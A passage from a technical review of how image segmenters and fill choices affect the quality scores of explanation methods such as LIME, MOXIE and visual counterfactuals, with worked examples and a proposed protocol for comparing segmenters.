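- f₁ = |p_kept − p_orig|, the change in the classifier's confidence in its original class;
- f₂ = 100 × (number of segments kept) / (number of segments in the partition).

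The objectives conflict, because keeping fewer segments usually changes the confidence more. MOXIE therefore returns a Pareto front, which contains every set it found that no other set improves on in one objective without doing worse in the other. It finds these sets with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with 50 random sets and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. A run of 50 generations takes 2,500 queries.

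The hypervolume summarises a front as one number between 0 and 1. With f₂ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each set covers a rectangle of area (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂), and the hypervolume is the total area that the front's rectangles cover. For example, one front for a picture of a skin cancer included sets with 15%, 22% and 36% of the segments, which changed the confidence by 0.969, 0.789 and 0.299. The largest set alone covers 0.701 × 0.64 = 0.45, and the other two raise the total to 0.48.

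Chowdhury and Dubey explained the predictions of a DenseNet121, a standard neural network, for 50 pictures of blood cells from BloodMNIST and 50 pictures of skin lesions from HAM10000. They divided every picture into about 100 segments with each of four segmenters and averaged ten runs per picture. The last two columns leave out the classes whose pictures were easiest to explain.

| Segmenter | Blood cells | Skin lesions | Blood cells, without easy class | Skin lesions, without easy class |
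|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 0.512 | 0.933 | 0.471 | 0.772 |
| Voronoi | 0.554 | 0.923 | 0.517 | 0.741 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.669 | 0.933 | 0.642 | 0.769 |
| Watershed | 0.675 | 0.939 | 0.648 | 0.789 |

On blood cells, Felzenszwalb's method and Watershed scored well above SLIC and the Voronoi cells. SLIC scored slightly lower than the Voronoi cells, which ignore the picture's content, so following the colours did not help SLIC by this measure. On skin lesions, all four scored almost the same. Leaving out the easy class widened these gaps, but only 12 pictures remained.

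The paper's significance tests compare MOXIE with LIME, not one segmenter with another. If we treat the four sets of blood-cell results as independent, a rough calculation puts Watershed's lead over SLIC at nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. Voronoi's lead over SLIC comes out at less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Even the larger difference has more than one possible cause. Because f₂ counts segments instead of pixels, a segmenter can score well by putting much of the picture in a few large segments. Such a segmenter may also make the search easier. MOXIE's random starting sets keep each segment with probability 0.3, so a set includes two particular segments 9% of the time, but six particular segments less than 0.1% of the time. The search makes only 2,500 queries among about 10³⁰ possible sets, so a better starting set could affect the result.

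The hypervolume also doesn't show which pixels MOXIE kept with each segmenter, and Chowdhury and Dubey don't report how much those pixels overlap. Even within one front, the larger sets for the skin cancer image left out some segments that the smaller ones contained, and added surrounding skin and parts of the picture's border.

### Why keeping and removing give different answers

A preserving set is a set of segments that is enough to produce the prediction on its own, and a removal counterfactual is a set whose removal changes the prediction. If revealing more of the image never changes the prediction once a preserving set is visible, every preserving set shares at least one segment with every removal counterfactual. Otherwise, removing the counterfactual would leave the whole preserving set visible, and the predicted class would stay the same.

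The two kinds of explanation can still differ greatly in size. If a classifier's answer requires all of several parts, covering one part is enough to change the answer, but preserving it means keeping them all. If any one part is enough for the answer, keeping one preserves it, but changing it means covering them all. The four-cell classifier from earlier, f = 0.1 + 0.6ab + 0.3c, shows how the segmenter affects each kind of explanation. As before, the class changes when the score falls below 0.5.

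| Partition | Smallest preserving set | Smallest removal counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | {a} and {b} | {a} or {b} |
| {a,b}, {c}, {d} | {a,b} | {a,b} |
| {a,d}, {b,c} | the whole picture | {a,d} or {b,c} |

Joining a and b doubles the area of the smallest removal counterfactual but doesn't affect the smallest preserving set. The last partition doubles the area of both. A segmenter that does well in MOXIE's comparison may therefore do badly in a search like SEDC.

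For example, the classifier labelled 38 of the 50 skin lesion pictures as common moles, and its confidence in that label stayed nearly as high when MOXIE kept only about 1% of the picture. It probably gives the same label to a picture that is almost entirely black. These pictures are therefore very easy for MOXIE, but SEDC with a black fill might never find a removal counterfactual for them, whichever segmenter it used.

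### Generated content in a chosen region

A generated counterfactual changes an image so that the classifier predicts a chosen class, such as "bulbul" for a photograph of a jay. In that example, from *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so it is unclear which change affected the prediction. The paper's own method allows changes only inside a region fixed in advance.

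The method builds on an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, a generative network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. The method adds noise to the region and removes it step by step, while the classifier's gradient steers the new content towards the chosen class. Everything outside the region stays the same.

By default, the method selects the region by computing the classifier's integrated gradients, adding up their absolute values in each small square of a grid, and taking the highest-scoring squares until they cover a set share of the image. Sobieski and colleagues also tried object masks from LangSAM, which combines SAM with a text-driven detector, and irregular masks randomly assigned to images. They used ResNet-50 and three pairs of similar animals. The table shows how often the method reached the chosen class, in percent.

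| Region | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top grid squares, 20% of picture | 97.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Random masks, 10–20% | 87.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Top grid squares, 30% of picture | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random masks, 20–30% | 92.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| LangSAM's object masks, up to 40% | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 |

Edits inside random masks changed the class in at least 87% of pictures, even though the masks were not chosen to match what the classifier used. The generator can evidently find a successful change almost anywhere. A successful counterfactual therefore shows that the new content is enough to change the class, but it is only weak evidence that the classifier relied on the content it replaced.

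Sobieski and colleagues also kept the grid fixed at 20% of the picture and tried eleven attribution methods on zebras and sorrels. Success rates ranged from 86.0% to 98.4%. LIME reached 88.4%, Grad-CAM 87.1% and Occlusion 86.0%, so all three did about as well as random masks of at most the same size.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the segmenter, because the settings also changed for LangSAM, the only pretrained segmenter in these experiments. The LangSAM runs kept more of the original content in the region and left out pictures in which the mask covered more than 40% of the image. Their results were also less realistic by a standard measure, which Sobieski and colleagues attribute partly to editing whole animals and partly to using fewer pictures.

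The content of the explanation clearly changes with the region. When Sobieski and colleagues drew regions by hand on a picture of a cat, they could change the prediction to "tiger" by giving tiger colouring to either the paws or the snout. Two people who each saw only one of these pictures could form different ideas of what the classifier relies on.

### SAM as a filter on possible edits

Some methods take the new content from other photographs. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) does this without a segmenter. It uses a late layer of the classifier, which represents the picture as a 7 × 7 grid of cells, and replaces cells one at a time with cells from pictures of another class until the prediction changes. For two pictures, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps at each step.

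In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) add SAM to this approach. They prompt SAM with points that people have marked on each bird or dog, such as the beak or a paw, and rule out swaps involving cells outside the animal. They then use an attribution map to decide which of the remaining cells to try first.

They tested their additions with and without SAM's masks. When they built on Vandenhende and colleagues' method with ResNet-50, the masks lowered the average number of swaps from 2.9 to 2.8 for birds and from 4.6 to 4.2 for dogs. The share of swaps in which both cells contained a marked point rose from 64.5% to 64.9% for birds and from 40.1% to 43.5% for dogs. This second measure favours the masks because SAM received the same marked points as prompts.

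Zhang and colleagues also compared SAM with hand-drawn masks on 30 pictures of complex scenes where SAM had done poorly. The hand-drawn masks reduced the average number of swaps by 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the classifier and the collection. For ResNet-50 on birds, the average fell from 3.1 to 2.8. This suggests that the method can tolerate poor masks. Each cell in a 7 × 7 grid covers about 32 by 32 pixels of the original picture, so many of the errors along an animal's outline would make no difference. But the average doesn't show whether the method chose the same cells with both masks.

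Any mask of the animal, however accurate, keeps the background out of the explanation. That makes the explanation easier to understand, which is what Zhang and colleagues wanted. But if a classifier recognises a seabird partly by the water behind it, the method can't show this, because it never replaces the water. It would still usually find a counterfactual on the bird itself, so nothing would alert the user to the omission.

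### Segments from a contrast image

*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021) introduces CLEAR Image, which segments an image by comparing it with a generated version. For a chest X-ray that shows fluid around the lungs, a generative network produces a healthy version of it. Areas where the two differ strongly become the first segments. CLEAR Image then uses Felzenszwalb's method to segment the areas that differ only slightly.

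The classifier also influences the partition. CLEAR Image checks whether replacing any single segment with its healthy counterpart changes the class. If none does, it raises the minimum size of the segments from Felzenszwalb's method and repeats the check, until a replacement changes the class or the number of segments reaches the minimum the user allows. It then tests every combination of up to four segments, which means 793 altered X-rays if there are 12 segments.

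White and colleagues use a second segmenter, a pretrained U-Net (a network widely used for medical images), to find the lungs. The generative network changes the whole X-ray, and they discard the changes outside the lungs. They present this as a way to focus on the relevant area, but it also means that a counterfactual can never include a shortcut outside the lungs, such as a label in the corner.

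White and colleagues replaced their segmentation with plain Felzenszwalb segments and replaced the healthy content with black, separately and together. They then compared each segment's importance score, which comes from a regression, with areas that a doctor had marked. Their original combination did best. This is the most direct test of a segmenter in any of these methods, because one comparison changed the segments and kept the fill the same. But they did not report whether the counterfactuals themselves changed.

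With the original segmentation, changing the class required replacing one segment in 17% of the X-rays, two in 30%, three in 24% and four in 24%. The remaining 5% had no counterfactual of up to four segments. These numbers depend heavily on the segmentation, because two neighbouring segments would count as one if the segmenter had joined them.

For one of their X-rays, the regression predicted that adding either of two diseased segments to the healthy version would raise the probability of disease above 99%. To change the diseased X-ray's class to healthy, however, CLEAR Image had to replace four segments, including those two. An explanation showing what is sufficient for a disease classification would therefore highlight a much smaller area than one showing what must be replaced to change it.

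### No direct test of pretrained segmenters

No published experiment appears to have compared any two of SAM, SAM 2, DETR and Mask2Former (another transformer-based segmenter) in a counterfactual method while keeping the rest the same. The closest experiments are by Zhang and colleagues, who compared SAM with hand-drawn masks, and by Sobieski and colleagues, who used LangSAM alongside grids and random masks.

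Knab and colleagues' deletion check provides some indirect evidence, because every explanation that passes it is a removal counterfactual, though perhaps not an irreducible one. DETR's explanations passed as often as SAM 2's but were about twice as large, so the two segmenters probably led to different counterfactuals in many cases. However, LIME chose the segments, and a search for small counterfactuals might have reduced the difference in size.

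Such a search could narrow the explanation only as far as the segments allow. If SAM returned the chihuahua as a single segment, SEDC could remove the whole dog but not just its nose. The explanation would not show what separates a chihuahua from a French bulldog for that classifier.

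## Do the usual quality scores favour some segmenters?

Some scores favour one kind of segment regardless of what the classifier does, and the simplest cause is segment size. Chowdhury and Dubey warn that a score that counts segments, as MOXIE's does, makes segmenters with unequal segments look the most compact. In their examples, Watershed and Felzenszwalb's method kept fewer segments than SLIC and Voronoi cells but covered more of the picture. They did not measure the covered area on all their pictures, so it is unclear how much of Watershed's lead on blood cells is due to segment size.

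MOXIE's hypervolume depends on the number of segments kept visible rather than their area, so it can score two explanations differently even when the classifier receives the same picture. Suppose two segmenters each divide a picture into 100 segments, and the classifier's confidence changes by only 0.1 when just a certain 30% of the pixels stay visible. The first segmenter makes equal segments, so those pixels fill 30 of them. The second makes five large segments that cover exactly those pixels, and 95 small ones for the rest. In the hypervolume, the first explanation covers a rectangle of 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, and the second covers 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. If the score used area instead, both would get 0.63.

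Keeping the same number of segments doesn't solve this, because five of 100 segments can cover 5% of the pixels or 30%. This may have affected Chowdhury and Dubey's results for LIME. LIME always kept five segments, but its average hypervolume on the 12 harder skin pictures was 0.26 with Voronoi cells, 0.33 with SLIC, 0.49 with Felzenszwalb's method and 0.50 with Watershed. The last two could have scored higher because their boundaries were better, or because their five segments were larger and showed the classifier more of the picture.

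Even the number of segments is hard to match. *SUPERVISE* (2026), a framework for testing superpixel methods, compares them by the number of segments they actually produce, because most don't return the number requested. A method that returns more segments than the others can look better only because its segments are smaller. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026), which tests explanations for pictures of mineral grains, requests 60 SLIC segments and raises the request to as many as 480 if SLIC returns fewer than 30.

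### Deletion, insertion and symmetric relevance gain

Deletion and insertion tests score a whole ranking, so they don't require a choice of explanation size. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) calls the deletion score MIF, for "most influential first". It is the classifier's average confidence over all the deletion steps. LIF is the same average for the opposite order, least influential first. A good ranking has a low MIF and a high LIF.

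An insertion test produces the same altered pictures as removing the least important parts first, only in reverse, so the insertion score equals LIF if the fill is the same. The symmetric relevance gain combines the two tests:

SRG = LIF − MIF.

For the four-cell classifier from earlier, f = 0.1 + 0.6ab + 0.3c, the ranking a, b, c, d gives these readings:

| Share of picture removed | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | All | Average |
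|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential first | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Least influential first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

The gain is 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18. Cells a, b and c have the same Shapley value, so the ranking a, c, b, d is just as good. This ranking lowers MIF to 0.34, which looks like an improvement, but it also lowers LIF to 0.52, so the gain is still 0.18.

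A random ranking has the same MIF and LIF scores on average, and this baseline score depends on the fill and the segments. If the baseline is 0.35 with one segmenter and 0.40 with another, deletion scores of 0.20 and 0.25, respectively, are both 0.15 below the baseline, although the first looks better.

### Whole segments or equal numbers of pixels

Subtracting one score from the other removes the baseline, but the partition can still affect the result if each step removes a whole segment. The next table shows the test results for the three partitions of the four-cell picture, with segments ranked by their Shapley values. The last column shows the results when each step removes a quarter of the pixels instead, with ties in rank broken at random.

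| Partition | MIF | Random order | LIF | SRG, whole segments | SRG, equal pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| {a,b}, {c}, {d} | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| {a,d}, {b,c} | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Joining a and b raises the gain from 0.18 to 0.30, although the pixel ranking a, b, c, d fits both partitions. The test takes three steps instead of four and never uses a picture in which only one of the two cells is missing. The advantage disappears when every step changes the same number of pixels. The third partition still scores lower, as it should, because it gives the bare wall d the same rank as a.

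Telnoff and colleagues removed whole regions when they compared text boxes and superpixels. The number of regions ranged from 16 for the plain grid to at least 71 for SLIC on some pages. The mineral study removed SLIC segments in 20 groups, each with about the same number of segments, so a step removed more of the image when its segments were large.

Pihlgren and Främling instead removed equal numbers of pixels at each step, taking ten readings from the untouched picture to the fully covered one. Each step removed 11% of the picture, or about five of their 49 segments. When pixels had the same value, the program removed them in an arbitrary fixed order. This hardly matters with such small segments. But a SAM mask that covered 40% of the picture would take more than three steps to remove, and the arbitrary order would determine which part of the object disappeared first.

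Breaking ties at random and averaging over several repeats avoids this. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), on explanations for very large pictures, breaks ties at random in a related test of whether the top-ranked pixel falls on a marked object. If a hit by any of the tied pixels counted, a map with the same value everywhere would get a perfect score.

The size of the deletion steps matters too. On a page of a million pixels, a first step of 10% removes a 200-pixel printed code along with 99,800 other pixels, so the test can't tell a segmenter that isolated the code from one that merged it with a large patch of paper. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* adds a deletion test on a logarithmic scale because the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of a large picture. Steps of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% would distinguish the two segmenters.

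Pixel-level tests have their own bias. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) presents a method that gives each part of a bird a single value and spreads it evenly over the part's pixels. On 200 pictures, the method's deletion score was 17.2, against 9.1 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). The paper attributes such gaps to the test, which gives better scores to maps that concentrate on the few pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive. The part-based method had the better insertion score, 86.2 against 80.3. Insertion minus deletion is therefore 69.0 for the part-based method and 71.2 for Grad-CAM, a gap of about 2 points, compared with 8 on deletion alone.

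### The fill matters more than the shape

Blücher and colleagues measured how much the random baseline depends on each part of the set-up. They removed random segments from ImageNet pictures and recorded the classifier's confidence in its original class. They filled the gaps with the average colour of the dataset, pieces of other training pictures, colours sampled from the same picture, surrounding pixels extended by a simple algorithm, or new content generated by a diffusion model. The segments were squares, two versions of SLIC, or SAM's masks.

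Changing the fill typically moved the baseline by 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the number of segments moved it by 0.074, changing the classifier by 0.055, and changing the shape of the segments by 0.037. The shape comparison used only pictures with about 75 segments, so the last figure does not reflect differences in the number of segments.

An effect of 0.037 is small, but as large as some published differences between segmenters. Its direction depends on the fill. With the three simplest fills, the classifier stayed more confident when SAM's segments were missing than when squares or SLIC segments were. With the two fills that continue the surrounding picture, irregular segments lowered its confidence, probably because a whole missing object is hard to replace convincingly. A simple fill therefore tends to improve SAM's insertion score and worsen its deletion score, regardless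 of how the segments are ranked. This may partly explain Explain Any Concept's lead over LIME with SLIC, which was much larger for insertion than for deletion.

The classifier's training also matters. Blücher and colleagues tested two networks with the same ResNet-50 design by covering pictures with patches of plain colour. One quickly lost confidence in the right class, while the other stayed confident even when much of the picture was covered. The second network's training had included heavily altered pictures, and it had apparently learned to ignore blank patches. A fill that works well for one classifier may therefore work poorly for another.

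They then ranked several attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, in 40 set-ups, one for each combination of five fills, four segment counts and two classifiers. MIF produced 17 different rankings and LIF produced 23, but SRG produced only 7, which differed mainly in the lower places. For one method, layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance across set-ups was 0.0005 for SRG, 0.011 for MIF's distance below the random baseline and 0.013 for LIF's distance above it.

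This is strong evidence for using SRG to compare attribution methods, but weaker evidence for using it to compare segmenters, because segment shape did not vary across the 40 set-ups. The four-cell example shows that SRG can still favour a partition when each step removes a whole segment.

An explanation also has an advantage if the test uses the same fill as the explanation. When the test filled removed areas by extending the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with that fill had a gain of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for those computed with the average colour. Using the same segments presumably gives a similar advantage, because a test that removes the segments on which LIME fitted its coefficients runs the classifier on the same kind of pictures that LIME used. A test that removes individual pixels or segments from a different partition would be more independent.

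### Does later work agree?

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, confirm that the fill can determine the result of a deletion test. When they ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, the order changed considerably with the fill. They also tried SRG with more methods and fills than Blücher and colleagues had used, and its rankings still depended on the fill to some extent.

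They proved that this happens even with a linear classifier. If a pixel has the value x and the weight w, filling it with black changes the score by w·x, so a dark pixel hardly matters however large its weight. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the score by w times the noise, so the same dark pixel can matter a lot if its weight is large. The best ranking of pixels for black fill is therefore not the best for added noise.

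The insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider this reassuring. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike anything the network had seen in training, because the test starts with a blank picture. A method can score well by quickly making the picture look normal again. Segments that show whole objects may therefore have an advantage, though Picard and colleagues did not compare segmenters.

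One response is to retrain the classifier on altered pictures, so that they are no longer unlike its training data. In the original version of this test, researchers remove the highest-ranked features from the training data, train a new network and measure its accuracy. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues found that this can make good explanations score badly, because features that count against the class stay in the picture and the new network can learn to recognise the object from them. They propose keeping the highest-ranked features instead and retraining only the classifier's last layer, which takes about a hundredth of the computation.

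Retraining can make comparisons between segmenters misleading. If SAM cuts out every dog along its outline, the retrained network can learn that a dog-shaped hole means "dog" and stay accurate even though every pixel of the dog is missing.

### Outlines that survive removal

This leak can occur without retraining, because an ordinary classifier can also recognise an outline. Rong, Leemann and colleagues had already raised the problem in 2022 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, and Blücher and colleagues suggest it as a reason for the high confidence with SAM's masks. Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD, uses a fill designed to reduce the leak, so *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD scores next to the usual insertion and deletion scores.

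By default, LIME fills each covered segment with that segment's mean colour, which makes outlines especially hard to remove. Sokol and Flach point out that if the boundaries follow the edges of objects, neighbouring segments get slightly different colours, so the edge between them remains visible even when both are covered. Filling every covered segment with the same colour hides the edge between two covered segments, but not between a covered segment and a visible one.

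Some vision transformers don't need a fill, because they process a picture as a set of square patches and can leave some out. Blücher and colleagues found that leaving patches out affected such a network's confidence about as much as filling them with a diffusion model. Leaving patches out is a useful check, but it works only for whole patches, so the program would have to round each segment's outline to the patch grid.

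A generative network can hide outlines by replacing the object with plausible background, but the explanation then depends on a third model as well as the classifier and the segmenter. Picard and colleagues show the danger using the classifier that recognises animals by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the scene. The prediction doesn't change, so a correct explanation looks wrong. If the test removes the animal, the generator replaces it with snow, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses.

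### Inpainting with LaMa

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau tested generated fills in *Inpainting Insights* (July 2026). They began with a photograph of a sticking plaster for which LIME's default settings failed to rank the plaster first. They tried eight ways of choosing a solid colour, including black, the segment's mean colour and the average colour of the neighbouring segments, but none put the plaster first.

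Their method, LILI, keeps LIME's segments and regression but fills the missing parts with LaMa, a fairly small inpainting network. Quickshift's segments often miss a thin strip along an object's edge. In a picture of rose hips, LaMa used the leftover strips to paint the fruit back in, so the classifier's confidence that the picture showed rose hips stayed high. Lindl and colleagues therefore widened each removed segment by up to 8 pixels. LaMa then painted background instead, and the confidence dropped sharply.

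The study compared LILI with ordinary LIME and with LIME-G, the earlier generative version, using InceptionV3 and ImageNet photographs. It used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how natural the altered pictures looked to a network. This distance compares the network's internal features for two sets of pictures, here 10,000 real photographs and 50,000 altered copies, and lower is better. LILI scored 6.7, LIME 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5, so LIME's solid colours were rated as more natural than LIME-G's inpainting.

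They then checked the quality of the explanations on 100 photographs. The test crops the picture to the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted segments and asks the classifier about the crop. With *a* as the crop's share of the picture and *p* as the probability of the original class, the score is

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p),

and lower is better. The test uses whichever threshold for "highlighted" gives the best score.

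| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean crop score, segments not widened | −1.63 | −1.64 | −1.77 |
| Mean crop score, widened by 3 pixels | – | −1.70 | −1.82 |
| Mean crop score, widened by 8 pixels | – | −1.74 | −1.69 |
| Agreement between ten runs, from 0 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Seconds per explanation, roughly | 4 | 9 | 12 |

LILI's best result is 0.19 lower than LIME's, which corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. This is a modest gain, since the scores for the middle half of the pictures span about 1.1 with either method. Lindl and colleagues don't report whether the difference is statistically significant, and they chose the best of four widths on the same 100 pictures. However, LILI also beat LIME without any widening.

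The runs agreed with each other slightly less under LILI than under LIME, even though the segments were the same each time. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is because LaMa's fill for one segment depends on which other segments are missing, whereas LIME always fills with the same colour.

The study did not vary the segmenter, so it can't show whether generated fills make explanations from different segmenters more alike. Widening the segments could create a new difference. Adding 8 pixels on every side makes a segment of 30 by 30 pixels 2.4 times as large, but a segment of 60 by 60 only 1.6 times. With fine partitions, each removal would therefore take away more of the surrounding picture relative to the segment's size. The crop test would also be a poor way to compare segmenters, because one long, thin segment can force the crop to include most of the picture.

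### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Researchers should first match the explanations by area. They can do this by taking pixels in order of rank until each explanation covers the same share of the picture, such as 5%, 10% or 20%. If the last segment is too large to fit, they can add a random part of it and average over several draws. At small sizes, this puts a segmenter with large segments at a disadvantage, which reflects a real limitation because its explanations can't isolate anything smaller than a segment.

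The fill should be the same for every segmenter and should not depend on the partition, which rules out each segment's own mean colour. The comparison needs more than one fill, because SAM's effect on the baseline changes direction between simple and inpainted fills. A result where SAM beats SLIC is much more convincing if it holds with both a plain colour and an inpainted background than with only one of them.

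Giving each segmenter the same number of queries is necessary, but it doesn't make the rankings equally precise. With 1,000 queries, LIME can rank 20 segments more reliably than it can rank 100. The comparison should therefore be run once with a realistic number of queries and once with enough queries that the rankings stop changing. If a coarse segmenter scores higher only in the first run, its advantage comes from having fewer coefficients to estimate.

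An evaluation should change the same number of pixels at each step, break ties between pixels at random, and report SRG as well as the deletion and insertion scores. Shuffling the ranking of each segmenter's segments would show how much of the deletion and insertion scores comes from the segments alone.

Pihlgren and Främling come closest to meeting these conditions in their comparison of a grid with SLIC. They used segments of similar size and the same fill, number of queries and pixel steps. But they used only one fill for scoring and no pretrained segmenter, and they doubt whether such scores can compare different types of map. Knab and colleagues also come close in their comparison of SAM with SLIC, which used similar numbers of segments, equal numbers of queries and explanations of similar size. However, LIME used mean colours as the fill, and the main checks removed or kept whole segments,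 so SAM's lead could depend on both choices.

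## How can one measure whether an explanation depends on the segmenter?

Two runs of LIME can give different explanations even with the same segmenter, because each run draws new randomly altered copies of the image. If an explanation made with SAM differs from one made with SLIC, the cause may be the segmenter, chance or both. To separate them, one can measure seed stability, which is how similar runs with one segmenter are when only the random seed changes, and segmenter agreement, which is how similar runs with different segmenters are. Segmenter agreement is evidence that the explanation depends on the segmenter only if it is lower than seed noise alone would produce.

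Many studies report only stability. Knab and colleagues ran LIME 16 times per picture and calculated how much each coefficient varied. The average standard deviation was 0.010 with SAM, 0.011 with SLIC and Quickshift, and 0.012 with Felzenszwalb's method and Watershed. The coefficients were about equally repeatable with all five segmenters, but these numbers don't show whether LIME highlighted the same part of a picture with each one.

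Chowdhury and Dubey ran LIME with ten seeds for each segmenter and picture, which produced 4,000 explanations, but they only averaged a quality score over the seeds. If they saved the highlighted segments, they could calculate both stability and agreement from them without querying the classifier again.

The best published template for this measurement varies the classifier instead of the segmenter. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained six kinds of network to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures, with ten training runs for each kind. LIME's maps had an average correlation of about 0.85 between training runs of the same kind of network, but the correlations between different kinds were mostly low, even though LIME segmented the pictures with the same SLIC settings for every network.

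The procedure below is a proposal, because nobody appears to have applied this design to segmenters. Repeated seeds, correlations and equal-area regions come from published work. The rules for comparing segmenters and their settings are new and untested, and so is the transfer test for counterfactuals.

### What to fix and what to repeat

The classifier, the picture, the class to explain, the fill and the number of queries stay the same. As in the scoring tests, the fill should not depend on the partition. The researcher should also save each partition and reuse it for every seed, because Quickshift breaks ties at random and a new seed can move its boundaries. The seed noise would then include part of the segmenter's effect.

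With ten seeds per segmenter, the two quantities are:

stability(s) = average similarity over the 45 pairs of runs with segmenter s

agreement(s, t) = average similarity over the 100 pairs of one run with s and one run with t

Telnoff and colleagues define consistency the same way as stability, with Spearman's rank correlation as the similarity measure. Lindl and colleagues instead report Kendall's W, which has a different scale. For *n* runs without ties, the average rank correlation is (nW − 1)/(n − 1). Their W of 0.889 for LIME over ten runs corresponds to an average correlation of 0.877, but the same W over two runs would correspond to 0.778.

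### How low must agreement be?

Seed noise limits how well two segmenters can agree. Suppose that each map is the sum of a stable part, which the segmenter determines, and random noise that is independent from run to run. The correlation between runs with different segmenters is then

agreement(s, t) = ρ × √( stability(s) × stability(t) ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two stable parts. If the segmenter makes no difference, ρ is 1 and agreement equals the square root. Re Depaolini and Hasson use the same kind of square root to estimate how well a network's predictions could match noisy human ratings.

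Telnoff and colleagues measured a consistency of 0.432 for Quickshift and 0.792 for SLIC. If pixel maps were equally noisy, the expected agreement between the two would be at most 0.58, so a measured agreement of 0.58 would be no evidence of dependence. Text boxes and the plain grid had consistencies of 0.933 and 0.975, so the maximum would be 0.95. An agreement of 0.58 between them would be strong evidence of dependence.

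Comparing agreement with the more stable segmenter alone would be misleading. In the Quickshift example, 0.58 is well below SLIC's 0.792, but noise could explain the whole difference.

Averaging the runs before comparing segmenters raises the ceiling on their agreement. If single maps have a stability of 0.432, the average of ten has a stability of about 0.88. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged ten maps before comparing kinds of network, so the low agreement they found is more convincing, because little seed noise was left to explain it. A direct comparison of stability and agreement, however, should use single runs for both.

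An explanation can be stable because its segments are too coarse. In Knab and colleagues' example of a gorilla, Watershed's coefficients varied less than those of the other rule-based methods because it had divided the picture too broadly, into many large segments and a few small ones. Counting the segments that change sign between runs can instead make a segmenter look unstable because it produces more segments. In another of their experiments, the rankings were about equally stable with Quickshift and SAM, but an average of 31.3 segments changed sign with Quickshift, compared with 2.6 with SAM, because Quickshift had more segments.

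### Comparing maps with different segments

Two segmenters produce different lists of segments, so the researcher has to convert the attributions to pixels. One way is to divide each segment's attribution by its area:

a(u) = βᵢ / |Sᵢ| for every pixel *u* in segment Sᵢ.

Summing a(u) over the segment gives its original attribution. LIME's heat maps instead assign the segment's whole coefficient to every pixel. If a segmenter cuts a region in half and each half gets half the attribution, LIME's heat map becomes paler there, but the value per unit of area stays the same.

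Dividing attributions by segment area can rank noise in a tiny segment above a real effect in a large one. For example, an attribution of 0.5 spread over 5,000 pixels comes to 0.0001 per pixel, while sampling noise of 0.013 in a 100-pixel segment comes to 0.00013. It is worth repeating the analysis with undivided coefficients and treating a result that appears with only one of the two conversions as weak.

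Both maps are constant within each piece of the common refinement, so the calculation can go piece by piece instead of pixel by pixel. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, but 21 segments from SAM and 100 from SLIC overlap in at most 2,100 combinations. The calculation must weight each piece by its area. Otherwise, the many thin slivers that form where two boundaries almost coincide could dominate the result.

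For pieces with areas w_k and values x_k and y_k in the two maps, the weighted correlation is

r = Σ w_k (x_k − x̄)(y_k − ȳ) / √( Σ w_k (x_k − x̄)² × Σ w_k (y_k − ȳ)² ),

where x̄ and ȳ are the area-weighted averages. Replacing the values with their ranks among all pixels, with tied pixels sharing an average rank, gives Spearman's rank correlation.

The four-cell classifier from earlier gives a simple check. With the partition {a,b}, {c}, {d}, the values for cells a to d are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. With {a,d}, {b,c}, they are 0.15, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.15. The correlation between the two sets of values is 0.58. Because the Shapley values are exact, repeated runs would return the same numbers, so stability is 1 and the segmenter accounts for the whole gap between 0.58 and 1.

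### Which correlation?

Rank correlation is affected even by the order of regions that hardly matter, as with the scanned pages. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022), a study of text classifiers, found that two explanations with similar scores could have very different rankings because of small differences among the least important words. It therefore recommends Pearson's correlation, the formula above applied to the scores themselves.

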